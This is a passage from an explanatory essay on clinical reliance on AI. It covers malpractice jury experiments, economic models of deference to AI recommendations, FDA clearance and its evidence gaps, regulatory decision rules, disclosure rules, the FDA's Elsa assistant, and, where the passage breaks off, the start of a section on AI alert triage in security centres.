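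Error rates clearly changed the verdicts in the bleed case. In the cancer case they moved opinion the same way, but with roughly 136 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right, so they sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, because a program with a 1% rate is very reliable when it clears a scan. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a program missed a bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

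The 50% figure both helps and hurts the radiologist's defence. A perfect radiologist would overrule half of the AI's flags, so disagreement alone is not a sign of carelessness. But the other half of the flagged scans do show a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again before anyone gives the drug.

Giving jurors the AI's error rates also left much of the pressure to agree with the AI in place. Without error rates, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 23 points higher when the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found than when both had missed it. When jurors had the relevant error rate in both situations, the gap was still 15 points, and the drop from 23 could be due to chance. In the cancer case, the gap was 15 points without error rates and 17 with them. Publishing error rates may make jurors more lenient towards radiologists in general, but a radiologist who expects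 a lawsuit would still be safer agreeing with the AI.

### How advice can raise the cost of a mistake

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this pressure mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In the model, a designer chooses when a program recommends a safe action and when it recommends a risky one. The program and the doctor each have information that the other lacks. The program may draw on patterns in thousands of past cases, while the doctor can examine the patient. The doctor combines the recommendation with their own information and chooses an action.

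Two mistakes are possible. Playing safe when nothing was wrong costs c_I, and taking the risky action when something was wrong costs c_II. The designer and the doctor agree on these costs. If p is the doctor's probability that something is wrong, the risky action has an expected cost of p × c_II and the safe action (1 − p) × c_I. The risky action is therefore at least as good when:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II)

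McLaughlin and Spiess then add a cost that only the doctor feels, Δ_II, for taking the risky action against a safe recommendation and being wrong. After a safe recommendation, the doctor takes the risky action only when:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

The model also allows an added penalty for wrongly choosing the safe option when the AI recommended the risky one. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in medicine, since a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

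In the stroke case, the risky action is to call the scan clear, and the safe one is to delay the drug and scan again. Suppose the delay does 1 unit of harm to a patient without a bleed, because stroke treatment works best early, and the drug does 19 units of harm to a patient with a bleed. The radiologist should call the scan clear if the chance of a bleed is 5% or less. Now suppose that if the radiologist misses a bleed the AI had flagged, the blame does the radiologist another 30 units of harm. After a flag, the radiologist's limit falls to 1/50, or 2%.

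The AI flags a scan. The radiologist studies it, takes the flag into account and puts the chance of a bleed at 3%.

| | Expected cost to the patient | Expected cost as the radiologist feels it |
|---|---|---|
| Call the scan clear | 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 | 0.03 × 49 = 1.47 |
| Delay and scan again | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 | 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 |

The radiologist believes that calling the scan clear is better for the patient, but orders another scan. The radiologist does this whenever the chance of a bleed is between 2% and 5%.

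Here the radiologist over-relies on the AI despite understanding it perfectly. The flag has already raised the radiologist's estimate to 3%, as it should, and the added cost then changes the decision without providing information. Training the radiologist to judge the AI better wouldn't help. In extreme cases the doctor would do better with no advice at all, because a large added cost makes the doctor follow even an AI that provides little information and disregard their own knowledge.

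McLaughlin and Spiess show that the added cost can also come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, if doctors treat the recommended action as their starting point. In the stroke case, a radiologist who gives losses twice the weight of gains would have an added cost of 19 and a limit of about 2.6%, and so would also order the second scan at 3%, even without fearing a lawsuit.

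### Fewer safe recommendations, and silence in doubtful cases

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the program should issue fewer safe recommendations if doctors give in to them too easily. In their artificial example, the doctor and the program each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and something is wrong with the patient whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The table applies their formulas to a case where the patient loses 1 unit from either mistake and the doctor's added loss is 8, which lowers the doctor's limit from 50% to 10%.

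| What the program recommends | Patient's average loss, doctor without the added cost | Patient's average loss, doctor with the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Safe in 50% of cases, risky in the rest | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| Safe in 38% of cases, risky in the rest | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Safe in 23%, risky in 38%, nothing in the rest | 0.087 | 0.096 |

The added cost raises the patient's loss from 0.125 to 0.165. Cutting safe recommendations from 50% of cases to 38%, the best level for this doctor, removes only about a quarter of that increase.

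Withholding the program's recommendation when its own number is near the middle helps much more. One reason is that the doctor can infer that the program's result is uncertain, which would help any doctor. The other is that a doctor who gets no recommendation can't go against one, and so can act on the best estimate without fearing extra blame.

A program that normally gives the doctor a full risk score can also help by withholding middling scores. This removes information, which could only hurt a doctor who felt no added penalty for going against the program. But a middling score is little help in deciding which action is better, so a doctor who does feel that penalty can gain more from being free to choose than they lose in information. This depends on whether the program can identify doubtful cases, which has to be tested on real systems.

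The advice to issue fewer safe recommendations has limits. McLaughlin and Spiess prove it only for small added costs. They assume, among other things, that the doctor's private information is unrelated to the program's, given the facts they share, and that the doctor's other costs match the patient's. If doctors were already too willing to take risks, an added cost for ignoring warnings might improve their decisions. Withholding a recommendation would also lose part of its benefit if juries came to treat the program's silence as a sign that the scan was clear, or as a warning that the radiologist should have heeded.

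### From mock verdicts to real cases

The jury experiments suggest that disagreeing with the AI adds legal risk, but they don't show how much it adds in practice. Participants read a short case online and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and then deliberate. Doctors also tend to do better in real trials. In a 2007 review of American malpractice trials, the law professor Philip Peters found that physicians won about half of the cases with strong evidence of negligence and 80 to 90% of those with weak evidence. The mock verdicts are therefore more useful for comparing versions of a case than for predicting how often radiologists will lose.

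Most malpractice cases settle out of court, but jury opinion still matters because lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. A shift among individuals could also become larger in a group. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people who judged like those in the bleed experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed and 39% when it had not, though deliberation could then change their minds.

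Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. Nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, so a jury hears only about cases where the AI's flag was correct. Judging the radiologist by those cases repeats the mistake of counting every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance, regardless of what the radiologist could have known at the time.

Experiments on treatment decisions suggest that the added legal risk of disagreeing with the AI extends beyond scans and American jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 Americans to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment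 and added Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In their scenario, a physician gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
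|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points to the rating of either dose, and choosing the standard dose added 0.29. A physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose got neither increase. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, a physician could have either its support or the protection of standard care, but not both, so following and rejecting the advice were rated nearly the same.

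Tacconelli and colleagues therefore conclude that malpractice law needn't deter doctors from following unusual AI advice, despite some legal scholars' fears. Their evidence that accepting and rejecting such advice were equally defensible is weaker for the German physicians, who may have favoured accepting unusual advice by up to 0.67 points, nearly as much as the 0.72 points by which they favoured accepting standard advice.

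Fear of blame can also push doctors away from AI. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* surveyed 109 health and hospital professionals at one Romanian centre and found that those with a more defensive attitude were less likely to intend to adopt AI (correlation −0.31). The survey can't show which caused which, but the motive is easy to understand, because a doctor who never uses the tool leaves no record of having overruled it.

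Declining to use AI may be a poor strategy even for a doctor who cares only about lawsuits. Suppose an AI flags 80% of the bleeds that a radiologist would otherwise miss. If the radiologist ignored every flag, the bleed experiment suggests that jurors would side with the patient in about 68% of all missed bleeds, compared with 56% without AI. But the flags also let the radiologist correct mistakes before patients are harmed. If the radiologist corrected just over a fifth of the flagged mistakes, fewer verdicts would go against them than without the AI.

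### Sharing liability among doctor, hospital and vendor

Traditional legal doctrine puts responsibility for medical errors mainly on clinicians, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review. Radiologists disagree on whether this should continue. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

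The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, made several proposals in the autumn of 2026. Its October framework for AI that performs clinical functions would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). A framework on liability divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who covers the cost of a claim (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice (NewsBreak, *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*). Vendors, manufacturers or distributors would be liable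 for harm from defective products.

The effect of such protection on doctors depends on how far it goes. A law that stopped lawyers from treating disagreement with an AI as evidence of negligence would remove much of the added legal risk of disagreeing. In the stroke example, a radiologist with no other reason to fear disagreeing would go back to the 5% limit that is best for the patient. A law that gave complete immunity to anyone who rejected AI advice would also remove the legal reason to take a flag seriously, and could protect a radiologist who dismissed flags without looking at the scans.

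Making vendors liable would give them a reason to find and fix defects, which they are often best placed to do. But vendors that pay for missed bleeds and not for needless second scans could also start flagging more doubtful cases, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's results favour flagging fewer. Courts would also have to decide whether a particular miss was a defect or an error to expect even from a good program. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. That data would help hospitals choose products, and the jury experiments suggest that it would help doctors defend themselves.

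Hospitals decide which program to buy, how radiologists use it and how much time they have for each scan. If only the radiologist is liable for mistakes, a hospital has less reason to fund a second reading. A 2026 California law instead requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when using clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). Independent judgment takes time, so the law will have little effect in hospitals that don't give radiologists enough of it.

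Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models this conflict for an online clinic. Doctors can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, or make their own, which takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. An error costs 2,000 units, of which the doctor pays a share θ and the clinic pays the rest. Independent diagnosis also costs the doctor 60 units more in effort, so doctors choose it only if:

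θ > 60 / (2,000 × 0.05) = 60%

The clinic does best by setting the doctors' share of each loss at 40% and employing five doctors who confirm the AI's diagnoses. With 50 patients an hour, ten doctors working independently would prevent errors worth 5,000 units an hour and cost only 1,000 more in wages, although patients would wait somewhat longer. The clinic still prefers to have doctors confirm the AI's diagnoses, mainly because Xiao assumes that moving liability onto doctors creates steeply rising legal, administrative and staffing costs. These are 2,000 units an hour under the clinic's preferred policy and would be about 9,000 with ten doctors paying 60% of each loss. Xiao chose the figures to produce both kinds of outcome, so they illustrate the conflict but do not measure it.

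More liability makes doctors rely less on the AI in Xiao's model but follow safe recommendations more in McLaughlin and Spiess's, because the two models differ in what triggers the liability. Xiao's doctors pay the same share of the loss from any error, so they gain by choosing the more accurate method, which Xiao assumes is their own diagnosis. McLaughlin and Spiess's doctors pay extra only when they reject the recommendation and are wrong, so they gain by following it. Reducing doctors' share of every loss would therefore give them less reason to be careful, and they would still have a reason to agree with the AI as long as juries punished errors more when the doctor had disagreed with it.

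## Regulators judging medical AI from a limited file

The FDA judges a medical AI program before most patients encounter it, whereas courts judge one after it has harmed someone. The FDA's decision covers every hospital that may later buy the program. The agency decides mainly from documents the maker prepared, and hospitals and doctors usually see only a public summary.

### What the maker submits

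Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and usually doesn't have to test it on patients first. The predicate doesn't have to use AI, and FDA rules allow it to be a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had taken the 510(k) route. Another 22 had no suitable predicate and went through a stricter process called De Novo. Only two went through premarket approval, the strictest process.

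The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what the agency would like to see in the file. Makers should describe the data they used to build and test the program, including its limitations, the source hospitals, the scanners, and the patients' age, sex and disease severity. They should also explain how they established the right answer for each test case. If that answer came from clinicians, the FDA wants to know how many there were and how much they disagreed. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reproduces the full checklist, which also covers labeling and risk assessment.

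Much of this is meant to expose programs that do well in tests for the wrong reason. Suppose a clinic's doctors put a ruler beside every melanoma they photograph but not beside harmless moles. A program trained on those photographs could learn to recognize rulers and would then pass any test that used more photographs from the same clinic. The FDA therefore recommends that makers test on data from different sites and keep that data away from the program's developers.

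These are only recommendations. The FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026 and has put the final version on its agenda's B-list, which is for guidance it will publish if resources allow.

### What the public summary leaves out

Most authorized devices must have a public summary, as MedTech Dive notes. Windecker and colleagues read the summaries of all 903 devices. In 505 of them (56%), the maker reported a clinical study of how well the device performed. Another 218 (24%) stated that there had been no such study, and 180 (20%) didn't address the question. Many of the 505 that reported a study gave few details:

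| Detail | Summaries that gave it, out of 505 |
|---|---|
| Study design | 246 (49%) |
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients detected) | 183 (36%) |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 176 (35%) |
| Information on men and women separately | 145 (29%) |
| Information on age groups | 117 (23%) |

Sensitivity doesn't apply to devices that only sharpen images or outline organs. But a hospital considering a program that looks for brain bleeds needs to know how many it misses, and often can't find out from the summary. The hospital can't infer this from a good overall score, as the two mammography programs showed. Windecker and colleagues also found a few devices with a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.

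Newer summaries are not much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a review of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, found that fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and that the race or ethnicity of the patients tested was reported for only 15.5%. Lui and Wang (2026) suggest in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little help in judging whether a device is fair to different groups of patients.

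Evidence that devices improve patients' health is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials. Most of those trials measured accuracy, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial of any kind.

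These counts are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials by following links from the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any that the pages didn't link to. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomized studies among a smaller number of devices. Not every device needs a trial that follows patients to recovery or death, since experts can check a device's outline of an organ by comparing it with their own. Hospitals rarely have evidence from such trials about their radiologists either.

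Information missing from the summary may still be in the file. FDA reviewers see confidential material, so they may approve a device for good reasons that a hospital with only the summary can't check. The agency also collects reports of malfunctions after a device goes on sale.

### Missing studies and recalls

If clinical studies catch faults before a device goes on sale, devices sold without such studies should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) tested this on 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recall events across 60 devices. Of the 182 events, 43% came within a year of clearance, and diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109. After adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices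 without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7).

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies' products may also be more widely used, which gives faults more chances to appear.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued:

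| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Summary states there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices whose summaries didn't mention a study were recalled about three times as often as those whose summaries reported one. But after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

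Hardware is one likely reason for the drop. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner with a small AI feature may have no clinical study of that feature, and its maker may recall it because of a faulty cable. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so their estimate of 2.8 may be too high.

Ren and colleagues' estimate of 1.39 may be too low. Their method pulls uncertain effects towards zero to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. They also adjusted for the problems that users and makers had reported with each device. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for from the estimate.

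The table also supports Grossman and Milgrom's point that buyers should treat silence as bad news. Devices whose summaries didn't mention a study were recalled almost exactly as often as those reported to have none, so a hospital that took silence to mean "no study" would have judged their recall risk about right.

But recalls are a poor guide to tail losses. A maker can recall a device over a minor fault, and a dangerous device can stay in use because nobody has noticed the harm it does. A maker may also correct an error in a routine software update, which Lee and colleagues would not have counted. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 safety reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of patients the devices were used on and the number of unreported harms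 are unknown.

### Approving a device for some of the patients

The reviewer assessing the stroke program has almost no information about the patients the program ranked wrongly. Suppose that, compared with leaving the ranking to doctors, approval gains 4 units of health per patient if the program works in ordinary hospitals and loses 10 if it fails there. The reviewer has no good basis for estimating how likely either outcome is.

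The economist Charles Manski has proposed that regulators in this position use the minimax regret rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result the regulator could have had. Refusing a program that works has a regret of 4, and approving one that fails has a regret of 10, so a reviewer who must either approve or refuse would refuse under this rule.

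The reviewer could do better by approving the program for only some patients. If a share s of patients get the program, the regret is 4(1 − s) if it works, because the other patients miss out, and 10s if it fails. Raising s lowers one figure and increases the other, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

4(1 − s) = 10s, which gives s = 4/14, or about 29%

| Decision | Regret if the program works | Regret if it fails | Largest regret |
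|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Approve for everyone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Approve for 29% of patients | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

For any gain G and loss L, the best share is G/(G + L). *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) shows that when it is unclear which policy is better, the rule divides people between them, unless there are large fixed costs or ethical objections to treating similar people differently.

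By contrast, the maxmin rule, which kept the imaginary hospital from using its program, forbids using the stroke program at all, because any use could make patients worse off than they are now.

The maxmin rule and minimax regret also respond differently to new evidence. The hospital's program could gain at most 3.91 units a scan over its doctors, and after 300 clean tests it could still lose as much as 6.03. Under minimax regret, the hospital would use it for 3.91/(3.91 + 6.03), or 39% of scans. After n clean tests the share is n/763, up to 100%, so it rises a little with each test. Under the maxmin rule, the hospital would use the program for no scans until the 763rd clean test and for all of them from then on.

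Partial approval limits the worst-case regret but can raise the expected regret. If a reviewer is 90% sure that the stroke program works, the expected regret is 1 from full approval, 3.6 from refusal and 2.86 from partial approval. If the reviewer is only 50% sure, refusal is best, with an expected regret of 2. Partial approval has a regret of 2.86 whether or not the program works, so it is never better on average than the better of full approval and refusal. It protects a reviewer who can't tell which of those two is better, but a reviewer with good evidence about the odds should use that evidence to choose between them.

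The share also depends on the worst loss the reviewer considers plausible. If that loss is 40 units per patient instead of 10, the share falls to 4/44, or 9%. A maker that published the size of its program's worst failures could therefore change the decision even if it couldn't say how often they occur.

### Whether partial approval is practical

Manski developed the idea for drugs. In slides published by the National Academies, he recommends randomly assigning patients to the new treatment or the old one, so that doctors can compare the results and the regulator can adjust the share who get the new one. He regards limited-term sales licenses as a second-best version. Under such a license, the maker could sell a limited amount while its trials continued, with a higher limit for stronger evidence.

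*Healthcare Economist*, a blog on health policy, raises several objections to limiting doses. Even an expert can't say whether 1,000 or 1,200 doses is the right limit. A limit is also hard to defend in public, because people will ask why a good drug isn't available to everyone, or why a dangerous one is on sale at all. Insurers might refuse to pay until full approval, which could be years away.

Some of these problems are smaller for software. A hospital can run a program on a random 29% of its scans without rationing a physical supply, and can switch it off if something goes wrong. A limit would also reduce the damage from a faulty update that makes the program fail everywhere at once. But the hospital has to install the program and train its staff even to use it on only a few patients. Fixed costs like these weaken Manski's case, and approving the program for some hospitals would often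 make more sense than approving it for some patients in every hospital.

Random assignment is also wasteful when the regulator knows where a program is weak. If the file shows that the stroke program works well on adults but has no data on children, the FDA can approve it for adults only. A 29% limit is more useful when there is little evidence for any group of patients.

Lee and colleagues suggest something close to a limited-term license, a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies data confirming that the device works. This would be simpler than capping the number of patients, and it would give makers a reason to finish their studies. But it would put every patient at risk from the start, and the FDA might find it hard to withdraw a device that hospitals depend on.

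The regulator will learn little from either approach unless someone checks what happened to the patients. If hospitals don't look for bleeds the program missed, a year of limited use will seem to confirm that it is safe.

### Harms that nobody sees

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that regulators are too cautious because some harms are easier to see than others. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and the regulator may have to answer to Congress, but people who die because a good drug was delayed don't know that it could have saved them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that stricter American drug laws had made patients worse off, because they lost more from missing out on new medicines than they gained from being protected from bad ones.

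Fear of public criticism can affect a reviewer much as fear of blame affects the radiologist. Suppose the reviewer of the stroke program expects criticism that adds 10 units of loss per patient if the program fails, and expects none for refusing a program that works. A reviewer who applies minimax regret to their own losses would then approve the program for 4/24, or 17%, of patients. This raises the patients' largest regret from 2.86 to 3.33. A reviewer who instead minimizes their own expected loss must be 83% sure that the program works before approving it for everyone, although 71% would be enough if only the patients' losses counted.

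The criticism is harder to apply to medical AI. The FDA has let hundreds of AI devices onto the market without a reported clinical study, so it doesn't seem too afraid of blame to approve them. The harms of approval can be as hard to see as the harms of delay. If a program misses an early tumour on a scan and the doctor agrees with it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later and never suspect the software. A regulator who responds mainly to visible harm could then be too lenient.

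In both cases, the regulator needs to count harms that would otherwise go unseen. A random rollout would help, because it allows a comparison between similar patients with and without the program. Harm from delay would then show up as worse results among patients without the program, and harm from undetected failures as worse results among patients with it.

### What makers must tell users

Some clinical software never goes through FDA review because Congress, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, excluded certain programs from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the program isn't meant to analyze medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so software that reads scans remains a device. Another is that the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software,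 according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that suggests a drug based on a patient's records might qualify.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets these conditions. The new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final, though guidance isn't legally binding. The agency will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, though the guidance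 doesn't specifically mention AI.

This puts much of the responsibility for catching errors on the clinician. Reviewing the reasons for a recommendation is useful if it helps the clinician notice a mistake. But in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, medical students who saw explanations were more likely to accept wrong advice. A clinician might learn more from being told that the makers never tested the program on patients with kidney disease than from a persuasive argument for the drug it recommends.

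A separate rule, HTI-1, requires some of this information. Since the end of 2024, developers who supply predictive tools as part of a certified electronic record system have had to describe them in plain language. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies these systems. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the descriptions must include, such as the tool's intended use, the uses it isn't suitable for, who paid for its development, and the data used to train and test it. The rule also covers tools that the FDA hasn't reviewed. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

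ONC has proposed dropping these "model card" requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, would also remove 34 of the agency's 60 certification criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In August 2026 it was still a proposal, and the existing requirements remained in place. ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In a February letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels.

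The lack of evidence that model cards are useful is a reasonable concern. A busy doctor is unlikely to open one while treating a patient, and accuracy scores did little to help buyers in Erlei and colleagues' market when nine of ten systems were defective. But the main readers may be the people who choose software for a hospital. They can compare the test data with their own patients and reject a tool before any doctor sees it. A study of doctors at the bedside would miss that benefit. If the cards are too vague to be useful, ONC could keep them and ask for error rates in particular groups of patients.

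The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Under Article 13, the provider must give the organization using the system clear instructions that cover its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

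Neither article applied to these systems in late 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that a law postponing them came into force on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, Europe's existing medical-device rules still apply.

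Article 13 would give hospitals much of what American summaries leave out. But a provider could probably comply by warning that the program may fail on scans with metal implants, without estimating how often. A hospital would know to be careful with those scans but couldn't calculate whether the program read them better than its radiologists. Article 14's emphasis on making users aware of automation bias may also achieve less than lawmakers hope, since teaching Skitka's students about the bias prevented only some of their errors.

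### The FDA's own AI assistant

FDA staff also have to decide how far to rely on AI. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, for employees across the agency. Officials said it would help staff read, write and summarize documents, including reports of side effects, and would speed up reviews of clinical trial plans. They also said that Elsa kept information inside the agency and that its models did not train on data that companies submitted.

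Staff gave journalists less consistent accounts. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented research. One said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The news site NOTUS also reported false citations and broken links, as summarized in EHN's *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains*.

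The agency's public statements about these errors were somewhat inconsistent. In June, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that officials said Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it with document libraries. In July, the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models. PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025) reports that Makary also acknowledged this.

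The claim about document libraries is plausible for invented studies, since a system that can cite only documents in a library is less likely to make one up. It can still misread a real study or leave out the most important result. The press accounts rely on a small number of mostly anonymous employees. They show that Elsa made serious errors but can't show how often, or whether reviewers made fewer mistakes without it.

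Staff can check Elsa's output, but some errors are easier to catch than others. A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation in a minute and find that the study doesn't exist. If Elsa leaves a death out of a summary of side effects, nothing in the summary looks wrong, and the reviewer will find the omission only by reading the original reports. Spot checks also tend to miss rare errors. If two of 200 statements in a summary are false and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the reviewer has an 81% chance of missing both. Checking all 200 might take as long as writing the summary by hand.

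The consequences of an error also depend on the task. A reviewer can rewrite a clumsy email that Elsa drafts, but if Elsa misses a pattern of failures in an application, the FDA may approve a device that harms patients in hundreds of hospitals. A reviewer could reasonably use Elsa freely for routine work and read the safety data personally.

Elsa has since become more central to the agency's work. In May 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, available to all staff, along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of data and applications. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) reports that staff can now use Elsa to generate documents, analyze numerical data and build custom agents, but notes some uncertainty about the rollout. Better access to the agency's records may reduce the errors that staff described in 2025. But the 2025 accounts can't show how version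 4.0 performs, and a reviewer who learned the old version's weaknesses may not know the new one's.

The FDA is well placed to test whether Elsa leaves out warning signs, because it has decades of old applications and knows which products later caused harm. It could give Elsa a sample of those applications, count the omissions, and compare the result with what human reviewers caught at the time.

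## Security analysts and AI that offers to close alerts

A security analyst may have only minutes for an alert, far less than the weeks an FDA reviewer can spend on one application. Companies, universities and governments run security operations centers to watch their networks for intruders. Software in the center compares logins, file changes and network traffic with rules for suspicious behavior, and raises an alert when something matches. A junior analyst then gathers evidence and decides whether to close the alert or escalate it. Closing an alert means recording that it needs no further action, so usually nobody looks at it again. Escalating it means passing it to a more experienced analyst, who may lock an account or disconnect a computer.

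Most alerts are harmless, even though the rule that raised them often worked as intended. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attribute most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", which are events that match the rule but have an innocent explanation. For example, an employee on holiday may log in from an unusual country. An analyst who knows about the holiday can close the alert in seconds, but a program without that information may classify the login as a break-in.

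Vendors now sell AI that does some or all of this work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a Microsoft agent that closes reported emails it judges harmless, so that analysts review only the ones it judges malicious. The software company Elastic uses fixed queries to close obvious false alarms in its own security operations center, and AI agents investigate the other alerts before an analyst opens them. The vendor SentinelOne says its Purple AI can investigate alerts, reach verdicts and respond to attacks within limits that each customer sets. The company reported more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026).

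### Ten intrusions in 10,000 alerts

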